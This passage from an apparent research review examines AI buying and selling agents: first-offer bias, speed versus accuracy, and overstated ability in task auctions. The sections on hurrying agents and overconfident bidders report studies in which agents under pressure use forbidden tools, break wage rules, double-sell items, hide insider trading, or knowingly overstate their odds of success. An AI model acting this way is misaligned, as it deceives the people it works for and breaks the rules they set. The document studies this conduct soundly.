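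The loss is also smaller when sellers differ less in quality. If quality ranges only from 0.9 to 1, taking the first offer lowers the average quality the buyer gets by 0.025. The loss also depends on which sellers respond fastest. If the fastest is always the worst of the three, perhaps because it skipped the photograph of the dishwasher's error code, the buyer gets 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. The buyer loses nothing if the fastest is always the best. These results assume that the buyer can recognise the better offer, which false claims by sellers would make harder.

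### When stopping early is right

Waiting has a cost too, and a buyer that always held out for three offers would sometimes be making a mistake. Let c be the cost of getting one more offer, on the same scale as quality. A buyer holding an offer of quality r gains something from another one only if the new offer is better, and the expected gain is (1 − r)²/2. It should stop once this falls to c, which means accepting any offer of at least

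r = 1 − √(2c).

If getting another offer costs 0.02, the buyer should accept any offer above 0.8 and otherwise keep looking. If it costs 0.125, the buyer should accept anything above 0.5. If it costs 0.5 or more, the buyer should accept the first offer. Someone whose kitchen is flooding is roughly in this last position.

Taking the first acceptable offer can therefore be a good strategy, provided that the standard for "acceptable" is high enough. With c at 0.02, the first offer meets the standard only one time in five. Accepting the first offer 93% of the time would be right only if c were about 0.44, nearly half the whole range of quality, which would be implausibly high for a few more seconds of waiting for lunch. But this comparison applies only if offers vary this much. When they are nearly identical, even a tiny penalty for waiting justifies taking the first.

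Bargaining experiments show a trade-off between settling quickly and reaching a good contract. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9% of the possible gains, before any deduction for delay. The least capable tier settled after 2.75 rounds and captured 91%. It also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never accepted such contracts.

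But the models as a group took 2.98 rounds, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and at the experiment's discount rates this delay reduced the possible gains by 21% to 34%. Liang and Xu treat those rates as a stress test, not an estimate of what delay costs real firms. Their agents also haggled with a single counterpart, so the result is more relevant to the value of patience in general than to waiting for a rival's offer.

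### More search results, worse purchases

In Magentic Marketplace, assistants did worse when they had more businesses to choose from, although they should have done at least as well. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. With Sonnet 4, welfare fell from about 1,800 to about 600, and the best possible result was around 2,200.

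Bansal and colleagues suggest that early acceptance may be part of the reason. With a longer list, an assistant contacts more businesses that do not suit the customer. The early proposals are then more likely to be poor, and an assistant that tends to accept early proposals is more likely to buy a poor one. Under the welfare formula, an order that lacks even one required amenity has no value to the customer, who still pays for it.

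Early acceptance is a plausible cause of the welfare loss, but it does not fit all the results well. GPT-4o took the first offer every time in the results tabulated above, yet its welfare fell the least. Sonnet 4 wrote to only a few businesses however long the list was, and often to ones that did not sell what the customer wanted, so its trouble seems to have started before any offer arrived. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from about five messages per customer to more than 110 as the list grew, and its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues also consider another explanation, that long lists confuse the models. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving assistants the same 100 results and requiring half of the assistants to wait for several offers before paying. If early acceptance causes the loss, the assistants that wait should recover much of it.

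### Newer models

The 2026 studies test behaviors related to first-proposal bias, but do not repeat the test with offers that arrive one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore the newest model for which there is direct evidence of the bias. The evidence on later models is about how they respond to the order of options on a page and to an opening price.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, makes resistance to order effects a gate that a model must pass before its preferences count as meaningful. The benchmark asks 28 models to choose among real New York hotels and presents each choice in two different orders. A model that reads the options should pick the first-listed hotel about half the time. Kireyev fails any model that does so more than 85% or less than 15% of the time, and five failed:

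| Model | Chose the first-listed hotel |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% |

All five are small open-weight models. The models that passed include GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and, narrowly, Mistral-Nemo 12B at 80.7%. Size does not fully explain the results, since Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B also passed.

Kireyev presents the gate as a check for the effect that Bansal and colleagues found, but the hotels appear side by side, so no model has to decide whether to wait. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose evenly among listings and still took the first proposal 93.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 could pass *PriceBench* and also take the first proposal. The gate is still useful for choosing a buying agent. A model that fails it would gain little from a collection window, because it would wait for all the offers and then take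 the one at the top.

An opening offer can act as an anchor even if it isn't accepted, pulling later offers towards it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that when GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera, an opening price of $550 generally led to a higher final price than one of $520. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. In a market with several sellers, the quickest might therefore influence what the buyer pays even if another seller wins the sale.

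GPT-5.4 shows a stronger form of anchoring. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) recreated a classic market experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who can post offers or accept standing ones. Each trader has a private limit, the most it can pay or the least it can accept. After one side made an opening offer, GPT-5.4 traders on the other side almost always opened at exactly their limit. A buyer able to pay up to $2.50 would bid $2.50, giving away all its potential profit, when it could have started lower and raised its bid later. With GPT-5.4 mini the pattern was partly reversed, and in some runs the side that moved first opened at its limit.

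GPT-5.4's agents, however, improved on one another's offers a cent at a time and mostly refused standing offers until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. Many rounds ended before they could agree. They completed an average of 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, when the efficient number was six, and realised only 36% to 67% of the possible gains, compared with 79% to 91% for GPT-5.4 mini.

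Bansal and colleagues raised the possibility that first-proposal bias reflects a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. GPT-5.4's behaviour suggests that such a limitation, if it exists, can also lead a model to wait too long. The same model might hold out for another cent in an auction and still accept the first lunch offer it receives. The setting and the instructions probably matter as much as the model, so a firm would have to test its buying agent on quotes that arrive one by one to find out whether it will wait for a second.

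## Speed and accuracy of language models under time limits

If buying agents accept the first decent offer, a seller's agent gains by answering sooner. How much accuracy it loses depends on how it saves time. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its latency is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token, plus any time spent waiting for tools such as a search engine, and the agent's owner can reduce all three.

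Using a smaller model or lower numerical precision reduces the time per token. A smaller model does less arithmetic for each token but usually makes more mistakes. Lower precision keeps the model the same size but stores each of its numbers in fewer bits, which a chip can process faster. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values and four bits only 16, so using fewer bits makes the rounding coarser. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from 16 bits to 8 can double a model's speed with almost no loss of quality, while going to 4 can quadruple it but often damages the output badly.

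An owner can also have the model generate fewer tokens. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, often using ten thousand tokens or more on a hard problem, which takes over three minutes at 50 tokens a second. Shorter reasoning saves time but may leave a mistake uncorrected. Finally, the agent can skip tool calls and checks. This does no harm if the check would have found nothing, but it can result in a wrong answer if the check would have turned up something important, such as the error code that would have changed the dishwasher diagnosis.

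### Two timed contests

Kang and colleagues tested smaller models and lower precision in two contests that reward both speed and accuracy. They used open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. To control speed more finely, they mixed precisions within a model. They measured how much each layer's output changed when it ran at 4 bits instead of 16, then ran the least affected layers at 4 bits and the rest at 8. If γ is the share of layers at 4 bits, the average precision is 8 − 4γ bits, so raising γ trades accuracy for speed in small steps.

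The first contest, HFTBench, simulates trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares with second-by-second historical prices. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, each agent receives the recent prices, its remaining cash and the time left in the session, and decides whether to trade. The simulated exchange ranks agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices.

| Model | Average bits | Latency | Return in one day |
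|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 16 | 1302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14B | 8 | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14B | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14B | 6.4 | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 14B | 5.6 | 558 ms | 0% |
| 7B | 16 | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7B | 8 | 394 ms | −12.94% |
| 7B | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.25% |

Reducing the 14B model's precision from 16 bits to 8 barely changed its output, so the six-point gain in return came almost entirely from speed. Cutting the response time by another 88 milliseconds added three points. Cutting a further 90 milliseconds halved the return, and at 558 milliseconds the model's output was useless. The 7B model lost money at every speed. Kang and colleagues found that smaller models often missed profitable opportunities or gave answers too unreliable to turn into trades.

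The second contest is the video game Street Fighter. A 3B model at reduced precision played 40 matches against a 16-bit copy of itself, so a win rate of 50% would mean that compression made no difference. It won 72.5% of matches at 222 milliseconds per decision and 80% at 200. With further compression, its win rate fell to 62.5% at 192 milliseconds, 12.5% at 178 and zero at 153. Each action takes about 200 milliseconds to play out, so compressing the model beyond that point reduced its accuracy without any benefit from quicker decisions.

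In both contests, reward peaks at an intermediate speed, as it does in the stopping rule for deliberation time. Up to that peak, responding faster lowers quality only slightly and clearly raises reward. Where the peak falls depends on the task. In trading, the best agent was the largest model, at 713 milliseconds, because a bad trade loses money. In the game, it was a 3B model at about 200 milliseconds, because a poorly chosen punch does little harm and the opponent keeps moving. But the game's fastest model, a 1.5B model at 142 milliseconds, finished with a lower rating than slower 3B and 7B models.

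The overall pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact figures. The trading data cover two stocks on one day, August 5, 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world. The 7B model lost 12.94% at 394 milliseconds but 7.25% at 386, which suggests that a single day's return is very noisy. In their main comparison, Kang and colleagues also report only the best compression setting for each model, and they chose it using the same day's data. The 26.52% return therefore probably overstates what the same agent would earn on another day. In Street Fighter, the difference between 72.5% and 80% is three matches out of 40, which could be chance, but the collapse at 178 milliseconds is far too large to be.

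The location of the trading peak also depends on the simulation's assumption that an agent's price worsens linearly with response time. If the price worsened twice as fast, a faster but less accurate model might perform best. The fastest real trading systems respond in microseconds, so none of these models could win a race against them. Qwen2.5 is an old and small family by current standards, and a newer model might be both faster and more accurate than the 14B model.

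### When the first run to finish is the best one

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so if it answers the same question twice, its reasoning will differ and one run will finish sooner. Several experiments have found that the quicker run, which reasons less, is more often right.

*First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a method based on this pattern. The method applies a first-come rule inside a single agent. It starts several runs of one model at once, takes the answer from whichever finishes first and stops the rest. With four runs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, was 86.7%, compared with 75% for a single run. The last of the four runs to finish was right only 70% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was much smaller,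 from 72% to 74.2%.

The method also gave answers sooner. Averaged over all the tests, the first of the four runs to finish took about 7,800 tokens, compared with 10,600 for an ordinary run. But the method used more computing power, since the four runs together used about three times as many tokens as one ordinary run.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 runs per question with four open models. They compared the average accuracy of the shortest run, a random run and the longest run on three mathematics competitions.

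| Model | Shortest run | Random run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Each competition had only 30 problems. In a later replication, *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) gave 400 AIME problems to DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, with five runs each. Choosing the shortest run raised accuracy by 3 to 4.2 percentage points over a single run. The effect was weaker in programming, where choosing the shortest run raised accuracy by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.9 for Qwen3-32B, but lowered it by 0.3 for Grok-3-mini.

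The likely reason is that a run in trouble goes on for longer. Suppose f(x) is the distribution of lengths among correct runs, g(x) the distribution among incorrect ones, and α the share of all runs that are correct. By Bayes' rule, a run of length x is correct with probability

αf(x) / [αf(x) + (1 − α)g(x)].

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that QwQ-32B's correct runs on AIME problems average 10,700 tokens (standard deviation 5,700) and its incorrect runs average 21,300 (standard deviation 6,700). If half of all runs are correct and both distributions are normal, a run that finishes at 10,000 tokens is right 83% of the time, and one that finishes at 20,000 is right 24% of the time.

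Part of that gap exists because easy questions need less working and models get more of them right. But this can't explain the accuracy figures above, which compare runs on the same question. Dinardi and colleagues found that when two runs solved the same problem, the longer one had more words like "maybe" and "wait" per hundred words in 58% to 68% of cases. They suggest training may encourage this, because a common scoring method spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so padding a doubtful answer reduces the penalty per token.

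The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. With DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning, taking the first of four runs lowered accuracy from 30% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 and from 53.3% to 50% on GPQA, although it helped on two smaller tests. The pattern also seems to disappear on very hard science questions. Hassid and colleagues sorted the GPQA questions by how often each model got them right, and in the hardest third, correct runs were no shorter than incorrect ones for any of the four models. For QwQ-32B, correct runs were slightly longer, at 11,100 tokens against 10,600.

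Hassid and colleagues tried stopping once three of the parallel runs had finished and taking a majority vote among those three. This was more accurate than using only the first run to finish for nearly all models and numbers of runs. With enough parallel runs, it was still faster than an ordinary majority vote, which has to wait for the slowest run.

### Short by chance and short by design

These experiments don't show that hurrying an agent improves its answers. Nobody rewarded a run for finishing early, and each run stopped when it reached an answer, so an early finish was a sign that the work had gone smoothly. If an owner caps every run at 8,000 tokens, all runs are short, and finishing early is no longer a sign of smooth work.

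A token cap would reduce accuracy most on hard questions. For LN-Super-49B, correct runs averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 12,400 on the hardest third. A cap of 8,000 tokens would let most runs on the easy problems finish but cut off many on the hard ones before they reached an answer. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar loss when they directly controlled the length of a single run. Averaged over two smaller reasoning models on AIME problems, accuracy was roughly 30% at the smallest budget, compared with about 60% for single runs that could stop whenever they were done.

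Training a model to be brief seems to harm accuracy less than cutting it off. Hassid and colleagues trained one copy of a 32B model on the shortest of ten worked solutions to each problem, and another on a randomly chosen one. The first copy used 6% fewer tokens on the mathematics competitions and was slightly more accurate, at 57.9% against 56.3%. *TRiMS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model towards the shortest sufficient working. On a mathematics competition, the trained model beat the original whenever both had the same total time, but it did so by fitting in more runs and taking a majority vote, so the result does not show that one short run is as good as one long run.

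An agent in a race has a cruder incentive to be brief than either of these models had, especially if the buyer pays for wrong answers too.

Races between different models raise another problem, because the first to finish may be the one that does less work. In Hassid and colleagues' mathematics tests, an ordinary run of LN-Super-49B used 12,270 tokens and was right 47.7% of the time. The shortest of 20 runs of R1-670B used 12,750 tokens and was right 83.3% of the time. If both models generated tokens at the same speed, the first answer would usually be the weaker model's. The smaller model would probably generate tokens faster, which would widen its lead. Taking the first answer can therefore raise accuracy when the competitors are copies of one reasoning model under no time pressure, but lower it when they are different models.

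The reasoning models that Agarwal, Hassid and Dinardi tested all date from 2025 or earlier. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same problems, a given token cap will reduce accuracy only on harder ones. But choosing a short run should still affect accuracy differently from forcing a run to be short.

### Telling a model to hurry

An owner can also put pressure on an agent by stating a deadline in its instructions. This may affect the agent's honesty as well as its accuracy, even though the model and hardware stay the same. An agent with one minute to finish might break a rule to save time, or report a check it never made.

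*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measures rule-breaking in 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves. The agent has a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives up to twelve increasingly forceful messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The agent fails a scenario if it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

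Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models and found an average failure rate of 18.6% without pressure and 46.4% under time pressure. The increase varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% to 12.6%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 80.2%. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures, because the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios when asked whether they could use the forbidden tool.

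It is much less clear that the deadline caused the increase. The other five kinds of pressure, such as financial losses or the threat of replacement, gave averages between 42.8% and 49%, so time pressure had no unusual effect. The messages about time also described increasingly serious consequences of delay, promised closer monitoring and came from increasingly senior people. An agent under pressure had up to 156 turns in which to give in, compared with 12 for an agent without pressure, while the safe tool kept failing. Across all kinds of pressure, the first and mildest message produced more failures than any later one. This may partly be because models that break rules easily would do so early anyway, but it also suggests that being asked again matters, whatever the deadline. A cleaner test would send the agents without pressure the same number of messages, each only repeating the request.

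Two 2026 studies come closer to isolating a cause. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had no permitted way to complete its task. With urgent wording, the agent treated a firm rule as a negotiable guideline and broke it, but without that wording it explained that no option complied with the rules and refused. Comparing the agent's behavior with and without urgent wording is the right test, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

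*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) has a better control but studies targets instead of deadlines. In one of its simulations, the target for labour costs eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Agents in a matched control group, whose target never fell below the minimum, always complied. Across the simulations, once the target became impossible to meet lawfully, seven of eight models went from full compliance to breaking the rules 90% to 100% of the time within a single phase. If deadlines work the same way, they may do little harm until they become too short for honest work, and then may do a lot. In a race, the time available would depend on how fast the rivals are.

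The most relevant market experiment, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), simulated a second-hand market where agents bought and sold for their users. The agents ran on current models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some had to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. These agents tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times, compared with 71 times for agents under ordinary instructions. The number rose for all five models tested.

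Most of that increase came from more trading. The agents agreed to 1,921 deals instead of 1,457, so attempts at double-selling rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 per hundred deals. This rate is rough because the deals include purchases as well as sales. The deadlines also came with sales quotas and a price limit, which may have caused this small rise instead. Promising the same tablet twice could also be careless rather than deceitful, since the platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer.

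Hurried buyers may also have chosen worse sellers. The seller had double-sold the item, did not own it or had overstated its condition in 19% of completed purchases with deadlines and 14% of those without. This share rose by about ten percentage points in two of the three simulated markets, but not in the one where most agents ran on GPT-5.5. Agents also skipped checks when nobody was hurrying them, trying 188 times under ordinary instructions to close a deal before inspecting the item or before its delivery date.

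Other kinds of pressure have given weaker results. In *EAIR* (2026), stronger pressure to meet performance targets raised the number of episodes with violations from 21 out of 30 to 26 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents paid out more compensation but met their service target no more often. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable link between falling revenue and misleading messages, but the estimate was imprecise and compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to more than a doubling.

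There is even less evidence about false reports. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts the best-known case, an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024). GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure from its manager to perform, traded on inside information and hid its reasons when it reported back. The pressure was about results, not time. In the 2026 study's own tests of purchasing rules, agents under pressure to finish a task broke the rules but openly justified doing so. A buyer can catch this more easily than a false report, if somebody reads the justification.

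The most useful experiment on races to respond would give agents a repair request with a check that takes forty seconds. Researchers would tell half the agents that they have twenty seconds to reply and the other half that they have five minutes, then count how many in each group skip the check but claim to have done it.

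## Bidding for tasks with overstated ability

In a sealed-bid auction, agents would compete on price and their stated chance of success instead of on speed, so the repair agent would get its forty seconds. A buyer can see which reply came first, but to identify the most able agent, it has to rely on what the agents state or on what they have done before. The auction therefore finds the right agent only if agents can judge their own chances and report them truthfully.

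The gain is large when agents can accurately predict which tasks they can do. *MarketBench* includes a simple model with a cheap agent and a strong, expensive one. Suppose a finished task is worth $5. The cheap agent costs $0.10 per attempt and can do 60% of tasks, the strong one costs $1.00 and can do 90%, and the two abilities are independent. The average yield per task is $2.90 from always using the cheap agent, $3.50 from always using the strong one, and $3.70 from running both. If each agent correctly predicts which tasks it can do and bids only on those, the cheap agent takes 60% of tasks, the strong one takes another 36%, and neither attempts the rest. The average then rises to $4.38, with no change in either agent's abilities or costs.

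### The break-even bid

Real agents are rarely certain, so they have to price their uncertainty. Suppose the buyer pays b if the agent succeeds and charges a penalty if it fails, and the agent bears its own computing cost either way. With p as the agent's chance of success, it breaks even when p × b = cost + penalty × (1 − p), which gives

b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

If attempting a task costs $0.10 and failing carries a $2 penalty, an honest agent with an 80% chance of success bids $0.625. A weaker agent with a 60% chance should bid $1.50, but it claims 95% and bids $0.21. It wins the task, and the buyer's chance of success falls from 80% to 60%.

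The winner does badly too. If the auction pays it the next-lowest bid, $0.625, on success, it can expect 0.6 × $0.625 − 0.4 × $2 − $0.10, a loss of about $0.53. If it had bid $1.50, it would have lost the auction and avoided this loss. Under these rules, an agent that knows its odds therefore gains nothing by exaggerating them, but one that believes its 95% estimate will keep winning jobs and losing money on them. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) makes the related formal point that truthful reporting is only approximately the best strategy for a seller that misjudges itself.

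With a penalty this large, errors in predicting success affect bids much more than errors in predicting cost. An honest agent that forecasts only a fifth of its computing cost lowers its bid by $0.10, from $0.625 to $0.525. The weaker agent's overconfidence lowered its bid by $1.29.

### Six models and 93 tasks

For *MarketBench*, published in April 2026, Andrey Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan asked six models to forecast their own performance on 93 software tasks. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, with tests that show whether a fix works. Before starting a task, each model stated its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens it expected to use. The prompt did not mention an auction, so the models had no evident reason to exaggerate.

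Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated each model's bid from its forecasts, using the break-even formula and a $2 penalty. Each simulated auction had one bidder and a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, drawn at random between $0 and $1. A model that bid below the reserve price got the task and was paid the reserve price.

| Model | Stated chance | Pass rate | Auctions won | Reported profit per task |
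|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 |

Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.2 passed the same share of tasks, yet Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions as GPT-5.2. The bidding formula accounts for most of this gap. If computing costs are negligible, a stated 92.9% chance of success gives a bid of about $0.15, which is lower than 85% of the possible reserve prices. A stated chance under two thirds gives a bid above $1, which can never win. GPT-5.2 bid too high to win work that it would usually have done correctly. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) likewise notes that agents with poor self-knowledge can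 bid too high or too low.

The models also underestimated their token use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task but used 56,000, and GPT-5.2 predicted 2,900 but used 25,000. *MarketBench* gives the median ratio of predicted to actual use as 0.02 in its main text but 0.19 in its appendix. The higher figure is probably right, since *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, by Fradkin and Krishnan, gives 0.2 as the median across models and 0.02 as the ratio for Gemini alone.

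The most overconfident model, Gemini, also earned the most, which is odd. This is partly because the tasks were easy enough for bold bids to make money more often than not. But the size of Gemini's profit is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty for failure. Gemini failed 19.4% of tasks, and its forecasts were less accurate than if it had stated its average pass rate every time, so it presumably won the tasks it would fail about as often as the tasks it would pass. Penalties would then cost it about $0.33 per task, while payments could bring in at most $0.40, which is its pass rate times the average reserve price. Its profit should therefore be less than $0.08 per task, but the reported figure is $0.303. The reported profits seem not to include the full penalty for failures, and if so, they make overconfidence look more profitable than it was.

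The 84.6% figure is how often Gemini's bid fell below a random price. Gemini was the only bidder, so its wins took no work from a better model. The simulation measures how overconfidence distorts bids, but not how much quality a buyer loses when bidders compete.

### Harder tasks and more time to judge

Models solved about four in five of these tasks, which left little room for overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro. Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success beforehand at 99% on average, but solved 22% of the tasks. With the cost and penalty from the worked example, an estimate of 99% leads to a bid of $0.12, but an agent with a 22% success rate would need to bid $7.55 to break even.

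GPT-5.2 was underconfident on easier tasks and overconfident on harder ones. On the easier tasks, it estimated a 63% chance of success and solved 81%. On the harder ones, its coding version solved 35%, while a second copy of the model, reviewing the finished work, estimated a 73% chance of success. The two experiments used different prompts and collected the estimates at different stages, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the model's confidence seems to have changed much less than the difficulty of the tasks. A buyer who had learned from the easier tasks to adjust GPT-5.2's estimates upwards would have made its estimates for the harder tasks less accurate.

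There is only weak evidence that a longer deadline would help agents judge their own ability. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well estimates separated successes from failures, using the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made after reading the code but before doing any work scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini. Estimates from a reviewer who could see the finished work scored 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that doing the job first improves the forecast. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. If that is right, a fairly short bidding period may not make agents' estimates much worse, provided that they have time to look at the task.

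Agents also seem to act sensibly on the estimates they have. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one that accepted only those it could fulfil would average $0.50 per contract offered. The models overstated their chances of success, but their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious overall, and only slightly by getting better at telling which contracts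 they could fulfil.

### Choosing the most optimistic bidder

The winning bid can overstate an agent's ability even when the agents are not overconfident. Suppose three agents each have a true 70% chance of success, and their estimates are right on average but typically off by ten percentage points either way. The highest of the three estimates will average about 78%. With ten agents, it will average about 85%. The winner's true chance of success is 70% in both cases. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens whenever someone takes noisy estimates at face value and picks the best, because the choice favours options whose estimates were too high.

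The most optimistic bidder can still be a better choice than a random one, even if it falls short of its claim. Suppose that the agents' true chances of success also vary, with a standard deviation of ten points around 70%, and that the errors in their estimates have the same spread. The most optimistic of three agents will state about 82% and succeed about 76% of the time. That is better than the 70% from a random pick and close to the 78% that perfect estimates would give. With ten bidders, the winner states 92% and succeeds 81% of the time. Extra rivals shorten deliberation in a race, but in this example they raise both the winner's true ability and the amount by which it falls short of its claim.

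Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the buyer would have expected without it, and to move noisier estimates further. In the example, the buyer should halve the amount by which any claim exceeds 70%. If all estimates are equally noisy, this corrects the buyer's expectations without changing who wins. If some are noisier, it can also change the winner, because the agents with the noisiest estimates make the most extreme claims and would otherwise win too often.

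Bidders can protect themselves in a similar way. *Simple Auctions* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2013) models bidders who are unsure what an item is worth to them. A bidder may win only because it greatly overestimated the item's value, so it should bid more cautiously than its estimate suggests. For an agent selling its work, that means asking for more than its apparent break-even price. This protects the agent's earnings but does little for the buyer, because the same agent still wins if they all raise their prices by the same amount.

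Picking the most confident agent is worse than picking at random only when weaker agents tend to be more confident, which can happen without any dishonesty. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents in which each agent reported its confidence and the most confident one answered. In two settings with Google's Gemma models, this rule scored 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points below a random choice. In another setting, the choice of rule made almost no difference. If every agent exaggerates by the same amount, their ranking by confidence stays the same. In the study's main setting, agents stated 79% confidence on average but were right 52% of the time, yet higher confidence still went with better answers.

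### When the agent knows better

Distinguishing deliberate overstatement from ignorance requires knowing what the agent believes. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance could not explain any overstatement. The model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

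The accompanying theory explains why honesty is unstable in this setting. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a confident agent's failure to bad luck, so an agent that expected to fail could claim confidence without harming its reputation for honesty. The user's only protection is to doubt the reports, but this recovers little of what is lost. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss was information the reports no longer contained, which the user could not recover by doubting them.

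These figures come from a two-round game between one agent and one user, in which failure carries no direct penalty. The break-even contract removes much of the incentive to overstate ability by making the agent pay when it fails. But many arrangements are more like the game, with little or no direct penalty for failure. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that exposure or influence can reward exaggeration even when no money changes hands, and proposes payments that cancel this benefit.

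When only some agents overstate their ability, the damage depends on how many do so and by how much. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten agents, three of which inflated their quality scores enough to rank above all the others. Choosing by claimed quality gave an average of 0.55, against 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. When Prakash varied the assumptions, choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 versions, mostly those with at least 30% dishonest agents and medium to large inflation. Relying on unverified claims can therefore be worse than ignoring them, but the claims may still help when few agents exaggerate or the exaggeration is small.

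### Correcting bids with past records

A buyer that keeps records can replace an agent's stated chance of success with how often similar claims came true. If the weaker agent from the worked example has succeeded on 60% of the jobs where it stated 95%, the buyer can recalculate that agent's bid as $1.50, and the honest agent wins.

*MarketBench* tested a similar approach, but gave the information to the models themselves. Before each forecast, a model received a card showing its pass rate on the other tasks, the average chance of success it had stated, and how far it had underestimated its token use. If there were enough earlier tasks from the same software project, the card also showed the model's results on those. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79%. The average gap between stated and actual success, measured across groups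 of similar forecasts, fell from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points.

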